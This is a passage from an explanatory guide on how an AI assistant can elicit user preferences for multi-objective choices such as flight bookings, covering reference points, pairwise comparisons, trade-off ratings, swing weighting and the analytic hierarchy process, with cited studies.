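The traveller can fix this by revising the targets. After seeing B, they might reply, "I'd rather pay $350, and I don't mind 13 hours." A then scores 0.14 and B 0.25, so the assistant offers A. If the traveller prefers A to B, the assistant learns that v is below $37.50, which it could not have learned from the original targets. Most of what it learns about v therefore comes from the traveller's reactions to actual flights, which resemble pairwise comparisons (see "What does an assistant learn from a choice between two options?").

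### A wish or a limit?

"About $400" sounds like a wish, but "$400" in a short message could also be all the money the traveller has. Whether each target is a wish or a limit affects the recommendation more than anything in the scoring formula. If both targets are wishes, the assistant should recommend B. If $400 is a limit, only A qualifies, and if 9 hours is a limit, only C does. If both are limits, no flight is suitable, and the assistant should say so.

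Wierzbicki later separated the two by asking the user for two levels per objective: an aspiration level, which the user would like to reach, and a reservation level, which the option should reach if at all possible. Suppose the traveller hopes for $400 and 9 hours but would accept up to $600 and 12 hours. The function scores each objective 0 at the reservation level and 1 at the aspiration level, and a flight's overall score depends mainly on the lower of its two objective scores. B scores 0.75 for price and 0.67 for time. A is too slow and C too expensive, so both get a negative score.

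The two levels also replace the ranges as the scale. Between them, $200 counts the same as 3 hours. That rate comes from the traveller, so adding the $3,300 flight no longer changes the recommendation. But the traveller has to name four numbers instead of two, and may not have thought about all of them.

Even a reservation level isn't necessarily a hard limit. Wierzbicki's function penalizes an option that misses it but can still return that option if nothing better exists. If an assistant knows of a hard limit, such as the balance on a card, it should remove the flights that exceed it before scoring the rest.

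Applying a limit too early can also hinder a search. In *Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem*, Huber, Geiger and Sevaux (2014) used one reference point as both a target and a minimum requirement while a program searched for delivery schedules. The program sometimes had to pass through schedules that broke the requirement to reach good ones, so they advise waiting until late in the run before using the requirement to stop the search.

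### From search to conversation

The assistant can score every option when there are only three flights, but it has to search when there are thousands of combinations of flights, trains and hotels. A reference point can guide that search. *Does Preference Always Help?* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2019) tested this on evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary a set of candidate solutions and keep the better ones. It compared six algorithms that used a reference point with three that tried to cover all the non-dominated options.

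With two objectives, the reference point often didn't help. It became more useful as the number of objectives rose towards ten, because a fixed number of candidates covers the possibilities more thinly as objectives are added. But two of the six algorithms did worse in most cases than the ones with no reference point. When the point was far from anything achievable, several algorithms produced candidates that were spread over the whole range of trade-offs or ended up at one edge of it.

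In another test, with stock portfolios, a simulated investor began with a far too ambitious reference point and revised it twice. The measured results jumped after the first revision, partly because solutions were then judged against the new, more realistic point. These experiments are seven years old and had no human users, but they support Wierzbicki's view that people should be able to revise their levels as they learn what is possible.

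Language models now let users name reference points in ordinary sentences. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates requests into reference points, weights, priorities or bounds, and a separate solver finds the matching option. In a sample conversation about deliveries, the user asks for a balanced solution and gets one that costs €9,000 and takes 36 minutes. The user then asks for "somewhere around 30 minutes". The system treats this as a wish and offers 34 minutes for €25,000, although 30 minutes was available for €100,000. The user finds the cost increase too large, asks for something in between, and gets 35 minutes for €14,000.

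Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with a standard reference-point program and with NIMBUS, which asks users to say which objectives should improve and which may get worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user, and a hidden formula scored each option it saw. The simulated user looked at 5 to 7 options on average with ParetoChat, compared with 9 to 25 with the reference-point program. But ParetoChat's final choices were less reliable. When the hidden formula was nonlinear, they were the furthest from the best option in all four classes of problem. On problems with three objectives and a linear formula, telling the simulated user to continue for at least 15 rounds raised the number of runs that found the best option from 1 to 9 out of 30.

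A real user can't look up an exact score for each option, and may lose patience well before round 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an old model, so a current one would probably translate requests better. Ceyhan also tried ParetoChat on real courier assignments at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, but this didn't test reference points because the company's solver accepts only weights and priorities. The trial exposed errors in translating preferences, and Ceyhan recommends showing users the resulting settings so they can correct them.

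Barbati and Greco work in the opposite direction. Their user ranks a few options, and a program searches for weights and a reference point that reproduce the ranking. In their one worked example, a formula stands in for the user and ranks 4 of 584 possible selections of items. The program then proposes a new selection, which is the one the formula ranks highest. But very different settings fit the same ranking. Weights of 0.24, 0.43 and 0.32 reproduced it without error, and so did weights of 0.75, 0.13 and 0.13. So a program may predict someone's next choice well with a reference point that doesn't describe what they hope for.

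### Aspirations with nothing to maximize

For Wierzbicki, meeting the targets is the minimum, and the program should then look for something better. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, considers that extra step dangerous. Its agents' goals are aspirations, or ranges that certain quantities should fall into, rather than a utility function to maximize. In the project's example, a powerful climate-managing system should have a task like keeping warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, instead of maximizing some complicated function of temperature and GDP.

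The argument rests on Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Any formula leaves something out, and an agent that maximizes the formula will sacrifice whatever is missing. In the flight example, an agent that minimizes price plus v times hours would book a 35-minute connection to save a dollar, because the formula doesn't include the risk of missing the connection. If the traveller had asked for any flight under $500 and 12 hours, the agent could choose B and use its remaining freedom to be careful. SatisfIA's aim is for agents to use this freedom to meet general safety criteria, for example by preferring plans that change less of the world.

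SatisfIA distinguishes aspiration-based agents from satisficing agents, which still have an objective function in which more is better but stop before maximizing it. An aspiration-based agent has no such function.

But ranges leave things out too. The flight with the 35-minute connection also costs less than $500 and takes less than 12 hours, so only the safety criteria could exclude it, and somebody has to choose those criteria and decide what to do when they conflict. An agent may also go to extremes to make sure it stays within a range, unless its designers prevent that as well. If no option fits all the ranges, the agent has to decide which range to relax, and that requires a measure of closeness like Wierzbicki's. Finally, the user gives up possible improvements, because an agent that treats every flight under $500 and 12 hours as equally good might book the one for $499 when B costs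 $450.

How much that last drawback matters depends on what the agent can do. An assistant choosing from a list of ordinary flights can safely look for the best one, since the worst result is a poor ticket. For an agent powerful enough to manage the climate, a slightly better score is worth little compared with the harm an incomplete formula could do. So far SatisfIA has mostly produced theory and simulations in small test environments, which can't show whether its designs would work for agents that powerful.

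### The other kind of reference point

In psychology and economics, "reference point" usually has a different meaning. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed in *Prospect Theory* that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, which is often their present situation. People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, a tendency called loss aversion. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses weigh a little more than twice as much as gains.

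Suppose a traveller values an hour at $60 and feels losses twice as strongly as gains. If they normally take flight A, switching to B saves four hours, worth $240, but paying $150 more feels like losing $300, so they stay with A. If they normally take B, switching to A saves $150, but the four extra hours feel like losing $480, so they stay with B. Their choice depends on which flight they normally take, even though B is cheaper in both cases once the value of their time is included.

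The same habits can shape the targets people name. Someone used to flight A might ask for "$300 and 13 hours", a small improvement on that flight. The assistant would then recommend A, whose total cost is $90 higher than B's. Someone whose employer used to pay $650 for their flights might ask for "$650 and 9 hours", and the assistant would recommend C. Both answers are honest, but they reflect the traveller's past more than the trade-off they would make now.

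Showing the available prices and times first, as Wierzbicki's procedure does, gives the traveller something besides habit to base an answer on. It can also give them a new reference point, since $450 looks expensive next to $300 and cheap next to $700 (see "Does asking change what users want or how they judge the result?"). Sometimes avoiding a feeling of loss is part of what the user really wants. A traveller who would resent paying more than last time, even after seeing what the extra money buys, may be right to choose A. The assistant can't tell from "$300 and 13 hours" whether the traveller would resent paying more or has never considered it.

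## What does an assistant learn from a choice between two options?

A traveller who can't say how much an hour of their time is worth may still know which of two flights they would take. In a pairwise comparison, the assistant asks only for that choice. It picks the two flights to learn about the traveller's preferences, even if it would recommend neither.

### What one answer rules out

If the traveller makes no mistakes, choosing A over B means that v is below $37.50, the point where A's 4 extra hours cancel out its $150 saving.

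Now suppose that A also involves a change of planes, B is direct, and the traveller would pay t dollars to avoid the change. Choosing A then means

4v + t < 150.

On a graph with v on one axis and t on the other, the boundary is a straight line, and the answer puts the traveller on one side of it. With three unknown weights the boundary is a plane. In general, if utility is a weighted sum of features, with weights w and features φ, choosing x over y means

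w · (φ(x) − φ(y)) > 0.

Only the difference between the options matters. Adding $100 to both fares doesn't move the boundary. Doubling both the price gap and the time gap doesn't move it either, because a flight that is $300 cheaper and 8 hours longer than another also breaks even at $37.50 an hour.

A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, so ten choices can distinguish at most 1,024 possible users. Learning several weights can therefore take many comparisons. In an example from Stanford's slides, a simulated car drove erratically before any comparisons, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

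### Allowing for mistakes

People sometimes pick the option that is worse for them, because they are in a hurry, misread something or hardly care. The usual response model for this is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. For the flights, it says

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(cost of B − cost of A) / s)),

where the costs are total costs to this traveller and s is a noise scale in dollars. With s = 50, a traveller picks the better flight 73% of the time if it is $50 better, 88% if it is $100 better and 95% if it is $150 better. If the flights are equally good, the choice is a coin toss.

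Suppose the traveller picks A over B. Bayes' rule then updates the assistant's belief:

| | v = 20 | v = 60 | v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of A over B | $70 | −$90 | −$250 |
| Probability of picking A | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Belief before the answer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Belief after the answer | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The assistant now recommends A, which has an expected cost of $671, compared with $715 for B. There is still a 16% chance that A is the wrong flight. The possibility of a wrong answer reduces the question's value from $23.33 to $13.90.

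The noise scale is an assumption. If the assistant used $10 when the true figure was $50, the same answer would make it 99.99% sure that v is 20. It would then value perfect knowledge of v at about one cent and stop asking, although that knowledge would actually be worth $15.54. A traveller with v = 60 picks A by mistake 14% of the time, and the assistant would then confidently recommend the wrong flight. Assuming no errors at all is worse, because the assistant would give v = 60 a probability of zero, which no later answer could raise. Assuming too much error does less harm and mostly leads to unnecessary questions.

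*Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on simulated people choosing among the options in eight real datasets. One method treated every answer as a firm limit on the weights and dropped answers that contradicted others. The other used the Bradley-Terry model. Each method's score was the average share of its fitted models that put a pair of options in its true order. When every answer was right, firm limits did slightly better on seven of the eight datasets. When 30% of the answers were wrong, Bradley-Terry did better on all eight, scoring 0.856 against 0.799 on the smallest dataset. The wrong answers always concerned the most evenly matched pairs, so the test doesn't cover mistakes such as misreading a price.

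### Easy questions and near-ties

Errors also change which pair is best to ask about. The table compares the three possible pairs of flights, first with error-free answers and then with a noise scale of $50.

| Question | Information gain, no errors | Information gain, with errors | Value, no errors | Value, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B?" | 0.918 bits | 0.446 bits | $23.33 | $13.90 |
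| "B or C?" | 0.918 bits | 0.331 bits | $16.67 | $6.18 |
| "A or C?" | 0.918 bits | 0.648 bits | $23.33 | $13.27 |

If travellers never made errors, all three questions would yield the same information. When they sometimes do, "A or C?" keeps the most, because the $20 and $100 travellers would lose $260 and $300 by choosing wrongly and so rarely do. "B or C?" loses almost two thirds of its information, because the $100 traveller gains only $50 by choosing C and picks B 27% of the time. "A or B?" is still worth slightly more than "A or C?" for choosing today's flight, but "A or C?" is the better question for learning v for future trips.

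Stanford's slides give the general rule that the model should be uncertain about the answer, but the person should be able to give a clear one. A near-tie meets only the first half of this rule. Suppose the assistant knows that v is between $20 and $100 an hour, and can invent pairs of flights that are 4 hours apart. It first sets the price gap at $240, which breaks even at $60 an hour, the middle of the range. If the traveller makes no mistakes, each question that breaks even at the middle of the remaining range halves it, and after five answers the range is $2.50 wide.

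A sixth question would tell the assistant almost nothing. The traveller's v is now within $1.25 of the break-even point, so the two flights differ by at most $5 in total cost. With a noise scale of $50, the traveller gives the right answer at most 52.5% of the time, and the answer carries less than 0.002 bits. An assistant that assumes no errors would count the answer as a full bit, halve the range of v again, and rule out the true value almost half the time.

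Larger differences between the options make the same question easier to answer. The traveller who values an hour at $20 chooses correctly 80% of the time when one flight is $150 cheaper and 4 hours longer than the other. If the differences double to $300 and 8 hours, the traveller chooses correctly 94% of the time. This assumes that the noise scale stays at $50 when the differences double, which may not be true.

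Questions with nearly tied options are also unpleasant to answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* notes that two equally bad options are as hard to choose between as two equally good ones. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues pointed to earlier studies in which robots that asked difficult questions frustrated their users, and people wanted a way to express uncertainty (see "When can a user ignore a question without harm?"). This is another reason to choose questions by information gain, which favours pairs that users can tell apart.

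### Cutting the region and planning ahead

When several weights are unknown, the assistant also has to choose the direction of each cut. Olivier Toubia and colleagues developed the polyhedral method to do this in market research in the early 2000s. The sets of weights that fit the answers so far form a region with flat sides, called a polyhedron. The method finds the region's centre and longest axis, then looks for two products whose boundary passes through the centre and roughly across that axis. The answer should remove about half of the region, in the direction where the uncertainty is greatest.

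This works well in practice, but successive cuts can be nearly parallel and leave the region long in some other direction. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, therefore choose the cuts first and build the products to match. Each round makes one cut for every unknown weight, all at right angles to one another, through the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the region. With d unknown weights, d questions are guaranteed to reduce the ball's radius to at most

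√(1 − 1/d)

of its previous length. Many pairs of products give the same cut, which leaves room to pick one that people can compare easily, for example by using round numbers.

Wei and colleagues tried the method on 100 simulated headset buyers, who cared about price, battery life, comfort and noise cancellation. The four weights had to add up to one, so three were unknown. After 30 questions, or ten rounds, the guaranteed radius is at most 13% of the original. In the simulations, after about 10 questions, every set of weights still in the region correctly showed whether the buyer wanted more or less of each feature. The theory allowed for up to 39 questions. The region also shrank more steadily than with the older method.

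But the simulated buyers never made a mistake, which Wei and colleagues list as a limitation. A single wrong answer would permanently remove the true weights from the region, so the guarantee holds only if every answer is correct. The method would need something like the Bradley-Terry model, which allows for mistakes, before an assistant could rely on it with real people.

Both polyhedral methods choose cuts based on the current region, without calculating which later questions would be useful after each answer. Wang and colleagues use tree search to plan ahead. Their program simulates sequences of questions and likely answers, running more of its 300 simulations on the sequences that look promising. It then asks the first question of the sequence that most reduces the variance of the estimated weights.

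Tree search ended with a lower variance than the best one-step rule in 466 of 640 simulated cases, and a lower variance than random questions in 588. The cases had up to ten options and eight questions. The one-step rule was designed instead to reduce uncertainty about which option in each pair the user prefers. Tree search did better on that measure too, but in fewer cases (408). Planning exactly two questions ahead helped one of the simpler rules and hurt another. These results all measure uncertainty, so they don't show how often users would have ended up with a better option.

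### Starting from a guess about the user

Preferential Bayesian optimization doesn't assume that utility is a weighted sum. Someone looking for a home might want to live near the centre but not in it, for example, and a single weight on distance can't express that. The method represents the unknown utility function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions, in which options with similar features tend to have similar utilities. Each comparison updates the distribution, and a scoring rule picks the next pair. One such rule chooses the pair x and y with the highest value of

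E[max{u(x), u(y)}],

the expected utility of whichever option is better. It favours pairs in which at least one option could be very good, so users spend their time on options they might actually want.

In *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026) used this rule to help simulated users choose a home in Madrid. A neural network compressed 12 features of each home into six numbers, so that the system had less to learn. After each user answered 25 comparisons, the system tried to predict which home the user would prefer in every pair from a set of 50 listings, where random guessing would be right about half the time.

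The study also tested different priors, meaning what the system believes before the first comparison. In two versions, a language model first interviewed the user. In one, it then stated a weight for each feature. In the other, it only ranked the features by importance, and the program drew the weights at random around zero, with a wider spread for higher-ranked features. A third version skipped the interview and used the same fixed weights for everyone. The system received each prior as five made-up answers.

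| Prior | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Weights stated by the language model | 48.8% |
| Fixed weights | 60.5% |
| Random weights based on the language model's ranking | 61.3% |

With the directly stated weights, the system did no better than chance even after 25 comparisons. Eichelbeck and colleagues think the language model's weights were wrong and too confident. The assistant that assumed a noise scale of $10 was also too confident, but here the problem was present before the first question.

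The study reported that the ranking-based prior improved accuracy by 25% over the directly stated weights. Its advantage over fixed weights was only 0.8 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The interview also supplied limits, such as a maximum rent, which narrowed the choice of homes in the ranking-based version but not in the fixed-weights version. So the study gives good evidence against turning a conversation into exact weights, but little evidence that the interview helped.

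A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, simulated four types of user in these tests. The fixed weights favoured low prices, which probably suited all four types, so those weights might do worse with a more varied group of real people. Newer models may also estimate weights better than the one in the study.

### What a choice doesn't show

An error-free choice shows which option a user prefers, but not how strongly. A traveller with v = 20 is $70 better off with A than with B, and one with v = 36 is only $6 better off, but both would choose A. The difference would matter if they had already booked B and switching cost $40, because only the first should switch. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. With a noise scale of $50, the first traveller would pick A 80% of the time and the second 53%. But an assistant can't measure this consistency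 by asking one person the same question 20 times. It can instead ask about strength directly by requesting a rating (see "Which kind of question teaches most for the user's effort?").

A choice doesn't show the user's reason for it either. A traveller with v = 60 might pick A because they dislike B's airline. If the assistant considers only price and time, it will still raise the probability of v = 20 to 0.84. A noise scale doesn't solve this, because the traveller will avoid that airline every time rather than at random, and each answer will further raise the probability of the wrong value. The assistant could ask the traveller to choose between flights on the same airline, but only if it considers that the airline might matter.

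In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) approach the problem by telling people what the question is about. Their robot arm first watches a person demonstrate a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee. People can't attend to everything at once, so a demonstration might teach the robot to avoid a laptop but not how far to stay from a person. The robot works out which features the demonstrations taught poorly. It then adjusts its prior by keeping what it learned about the well-taught features, discarding what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assuming that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, don't matter. When it chooses pairs by information gain with this prior, it asks mostly about the poorly taught features.

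The robot can also name the feature it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on it. To interpret the answer, Merker and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model with a number for how much attention the person pays to each feature. A feature the person ignores gets zero and has no effect on the predicted choice.

In simulation, the adjusted prior without explanations scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The score measured how good the robot's preferred movements were. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. Twelve people then tried all four combinations of standard or adjusted prior, with or without an explanation. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest.

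The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered participants' scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The adjusted prior let the robot learn more from its questions but had no effect on workload. Participants didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations.

Merker and colleagues also compared the workload scores with those of 12 other people, who had taught a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for choices with explanations and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for choices and 24.2 for moving the arm, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and without physical demand the scores were closer, at 20.1 and 22.7. Choosing between options clearly took less physical effort, but the study found no clear difference in mental effort.

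The study was small, and its task was easier than it would be in a real home. The researchers told participants what the robot should achieve, so nobody had to work out their own preferences. They also told the robot which features the demonstrations had taught poorly, whereas a real robot would sometimes get this wrong.

Directing attention to one feature also has drawbacks. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked deciding for themselves how to balance the features. In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers didn't show how that feature compared with the rest. The flight assistant would have the same problem if it said, "Please think only about the journey time." Almost everyone would pick the shorter flight, and the assistant would learn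 nothing about how much they would pay for a shorter journey.

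## What does an assistant learn when a user rates a trade-off?

To find out what a shorter journey is worth to the traveller, the assistant can ask, "What would you pay to save an hour?" The answer is a trade-off rating, which states how much of one objective the user would give up for a given amount of another. In this example, the rating is v itself. If every traveller answered exactly, each would get their best flight, so the question would be worth the full $40.

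Few people know the figure exactly. Suppose every traveller gives an answer that is 30% too low. The $20 traveller says $14 and still gets A, and the $60 traveller says $42 and still gets B. The $100 traveller says $70, so the assistant books B instead of C, which costs that traveller $50. The question is now worth $23.33, the same as an error-free answer to "A or B?". If every figure were 30% too high, all three travellers would still get the right flight.

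An error changes the booking only if it moves the answer past a break-even rate, $37.50 or $83.33. The $60 traveller can answer 37% too low or 38% too high and still get the same booking, while the $100 traveller can answer only 16% too low. Small errors therefore matter only to people whose v is close to a break-even rate, and those people lose little. For example, someone with v = 85 who says $80 gets B when C would have been $5 better.

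Matching estimates the same rate from two concrete options. The assistant describes flight A and asks what fare would make a 10-hour flight equally good. A traveller who says $540 would pay $240 to save 4 hours, so v is $60. If that answer is $40 off, v is off by only $10, because the assistant divides by four. But Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, call such questions hypothetical, often hard to understand and seldom realistic. People also tend to reveal different preferences when they match options than when they choose between them (see "Does asking change what users want or how they judge the result?").

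The traveller may have no single rate to report. Suppose a journey of 10 hours or less gets them to Lisbon in time for a night's sleep, so they would pay $90 for each hour saved between 14 and 10, but only $30 for each hour below 10. If they think of the long journey and honestly answer "$90", the assistant books C, which is $160 worse for them than B. If they think of the short one and honestly answer "$30", it books A, which is $210 worse than B. The assistant would do better to ask how much they would pay to move from each flight to the next faster one. They would pay $360 to get from 14 hours to 10, which costs $150 more, and $90 to get from 10 to 7, which costs $250 more, so B is the right flight.

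### "How important is price?"

Many questionnaires ask for importance instead of a rate. The usual model gives each option a score from 0 (worst available) to 1 (best available) on every objective, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. The weights sum to one. For the flights, they imply

v = (weight of time ÷ weight of price) × (price range ÷ time range).

With these three flights, a traveller who says that price and time are equally important values an hour at $57 and gets B. Adding back the $3,300 flight that takes 6 hours widens the price range far more than the time range, so the same statement now implies $375 an hour, and the traveller gets C. To keep v at $57, the weight of price would have to rise from 0.50 to 0.87. The question "How important is price?" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody says which prices are being compared. Parnell and Trainor (2009)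 write in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* that importance weights have no mathematical definition.

People mostly don't make this correction themselves. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weight six features of apartments and of sites for a gas plant, then weight them again after the range of one feature had changed. They told the students to take ranges into account. Of 40 revised weights from 20 students, 19 moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and 5 did not change. Only one of them was correct. The required changes were small, which may be why so many students missed them, and the error changed which option came out best in only 3 of the 40 cases.

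Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt then tried a much simpler problem. Three cars differed only in mileage and weight, and mileage counted twice as much as weight. Then a discovery doubled every car's mileage, which should have raised the importance ratio from 2:1 to 4:1. Of 34 students asked whether the ratio should change, 24 said no. The researchers suspect that people think of "importance" as stable and judge it over some plausible range, regardless of the options in front of them.

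How poorly people adjust their weights to an attribute's range depends on the question. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods. Direct importance ratings hardly changed with the range, while weights from trade-off questions and from swing weighting (described below) changed, but too little. A later review, *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009), gives these results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78.

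Monat's own remedy keeps the importance ratings but changes the scale. The user names a price they would call terrible and one they would call excellent, based on their own experience, and the program scores every option between those two, so the ends of the scale don't move when an airline adds a flight. Monat tested this on 42 people with three cars priced within $200 of each other. With Monat's method, everyone picked the car that was clearly best on everything except price, and with swing weights, 41 of the 42 did. The methods differed mainly in the lower rankings, where swing weighting led 14% of people to rank a car that was $100 cheaper, and otherwise no better, above its rival. Monat counts this as an error, but some people might prefer to save the $100. The cars were also chosen to expose the weakness of scales that stretch small differences, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary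 choices.

*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* provides older evidence against relying on people's intuitive ranges. It found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights people gave for other ranges. Monat replies that nobody in that study named their own best and worst values.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting builds the range into the question. For the flights it goes like this:

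1. Imagine the worst possible combination, a flight that costs $700 and takes 14 hours.
2. If you could improve one thing to the best level available, would you cut the price to $300 or the time to 7 hours?
3. Give that improvement 100 points.
4. Give the other improvement points in proportion to what it is worth to you.

A traveller with v = 60 values the shorter journey at $420 and the lower price at $400, so they give 100 points to time and about 95 to price. A rough answer is good enough, because if time gets 100 points, the assistant books B as long as price gets at least 69.

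Textbooks on decision analysis recommend swing weights over plain importance ratings. Ward Edwards developed a popular rating technique called SMART, but later wrote with Hutton Barron that it was "not intellectually acceptable" because it ignored ranges. Parnell and Trainor, who quote this passage, report that many analysts still use importance ratings, and that their own students say they understand swing weights and then go back to rating importance.

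Patients also had trouble with swing weighting. Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, asked 459 Dutch adults with diabetes about glucose monitors, using both swing weighting and choices between devices. The most important of seven features mattered 14.9 times as much as the least important when estimated from their choices, compared with 1.4 times under swing weighting. Participants found the choices easier to understand (4.7 against 3.9 on a six-point scale), and more of them dropped out during the swing weighting (165 against 101).

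Whichello and colleagues consider the choices more informative. They are probably right, but a wider spread of weights doesn't prove that the weights are accurate, and the 1.4 figure is based on averages over people who differed a good deal. When the researchers ignored the points and used only each person's ranking, the averages were still nearly equal. Their formula gives a person's first-ranked feature about 18 times the weight of the last, so the averages could be nearly equal only if people ranked the features very differently from one another, or carelessly.

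The points were also a problem because more than 55% of participants gave the same number to at least two features, and nothing stopped them from giving high points to everything. An assistant would learn nothing from travellers who did this. If nobody gave one improvement more than 1.4 times the points of the other, v would always be between $41 and $80, and the assistant would book B for everyone, as it does without asking.

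### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, developed in the 1970s, asks for ratios in words. The user compares two objectives at a time, and the program converts each answer to a number from 1 for equally important, through 3 for weakly more important, up to 9 for absolutely more important. The program puts these numbers in a table and computes the objectives' weights as the table's principal eigenvector, a set of numbers that balances out contradictions between the answers. In the standard form, the user also compares the options in pairs on each objective, and the program scales the options' scores on each objective to add up to one.

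This scaling causes rank reversal. Suppose only flights B and C are on sale. The traveller says that B is 3 times as good as C on price, C is twice as good as B on time, and price and time are equally important. Then a third flight appears, which has the same fare as B but takes 16 hours. The traveller says that, on time, C is 8 times as good as this flight and B is 4 times as good.

| Flight | Price | Time | Overall |
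|---|---|---|---|
| **Two flights** | | | |
| B | 0.75 | 0.33 | **0.54** |
| C | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| **Three flights** | | | |
| B | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.62 | **0.38** |
| 16-hour flight | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Nobody would take the 16-hour flight, since B costs the same and is faster. Yet adding it moves C ahead of B, because the new flight gets a large share of the points for price, where B was strong, and hardly any of the points for time.

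In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) concludes that the method's rankings are arbitrary because it assumes people can weight objectives without knowing the options, which is the range problem again. Dyer proposes combining the method with utility theory. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, similarly avoid rank reversals by linking the weights to how the scores are scaled.

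Saaty's side has two replies. The first is that rankings sometimes should change when the options do. *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) retells the story of a woman who slightly prefers one of two hats, finds that the shop has a second copy of it, and buys the hat she liked less to avoid meeting someone in the same one. Her choice is sensible because she cares about being the only one in that hat, but the traveller doesn't care whether a bad flight exists.

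The other reply is to scale the scores differently. In the ideal mode, the best option on each objective scores 1 and the rest score in proportion. B then stays ahead in the example, because the 16-hour flight isn't the best on any objective. But a new option that is the best on some objective can still change the ranking. In *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Holder (1990) reanalysed a published study that had used this scaling to choose an operating system for British Airways. In the study, DB2 narrowly beat TPF. When Holder removed the third and worst candidate and rescaled the scores, TPF won by 0.68 to 0.62.

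Saaty and colleagues avoid this by setting the scale from the first list of options and keeping it fixed, so later options can score above 1. Existing options then keep their order, but that order can depend on which options were on the first list. If the traveller rates A twice as good as B on price, B beats C when the first list has only B and C, but C beats B when it also includes A.

The underlying disagreement is about what a weight is. Saaty and colleagues think an objective can be important in itself, apart from any set of options, while their critics think a weight only converts units of one objective into units of another. The critics are surely right in the case of someone buying a ticket, because the traveller will spend dollars and hours.

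Holder also objects to the 1-to-9 scale. If a user rates price weakly more important than time (3), and time weakly more important than comfort (3), consistency requires rating price absolutely more important than comfort (9), because 3 × 3 = 9. Users also can't answer "one and a half times". Saaty and colleagues reply that the scale is based on theory and did well in tests with known answers, and that some inconsistency is acceptable. In the flight example, a coarse scale causes no problem as long as the traveller compares the two swings. Rating price 3 times as important as time implies a v of $19, rating them equally important implies $57, and rating time twice as important implies $114. These values lead to A, B and C respectively.

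### How much better?

In a graded comparison, the user says which option they prefer and by how much. Suppose the traveller calls an option slightly better if the difference is less than $50, clearly better if it is $50 to $150, and much better if it is more than that. The $20 traveller would say flight A is clearly better than flight B, the $60 traveller would say B is clearly better, and the $100 traveller would say B is much better. The answer distinguishes all three, so it is worth $40, while a plain choice between the same flights is worth $23.33.

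To interpret a rating, the assistant has to know how large an advantage this person means by it. Another traveller with v = 60 may call an advantage of $90 "much better". The assistant would mistake them for the $100 traveller and book C, at an extra cost of $70. Some people use only the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle, so a single answer can't show whether someone has a strong preference or just uses strong words. (Star ratings of whole options have the same weakness; see "Which kind of question teaches most for the user's effort?") With several answers from one person, the assistant can estimate how they use the scale. With only one, it could avoid adjectives and ask, "Would you still take B over A if B cost $100 more?" Of the two travellers, only the $100 one would say yes.

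### When people refuse to name a price

Some travellers won't answer at all. One who says "I can't put a price on an evening with my daughter" may find the question offensive or have no idea of the figure. An assistant that mistook this reply for a very large v would book the $3,300 flight. Monat reports that people in Beattie and Baron's 1991 experiments found trade-offs hard to make, and that the two researchers suspected a moral basis for weights that stay the same whatever the range.

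Other refusals are meant literally. Psychologists use the term "protected values" for things people say they would not give up for any amount of something else. A traveller who won't fly on the Sabbath has stated a hard limit. The assistant can't represent that limit as a finite weight, because a cheap enough ticket could outweigh it. To find out which kind of refusal it has met, the assistant can ask about a real case, such as "The flight that gets you home for the evening costs $250 more. Should I book it?" Someone who would never name an hourly rate can often answer that easily.

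### Checking the number with a choice

An assistant shouldn't take a stated rate literally even when the traveller offers one. It can treat the number as a noisy measurement, like a reading from a cheap thermometer. A simple response model says that

log(stated rate) = log(v) + error,

where the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that most answers fall within about 30% of the truth.

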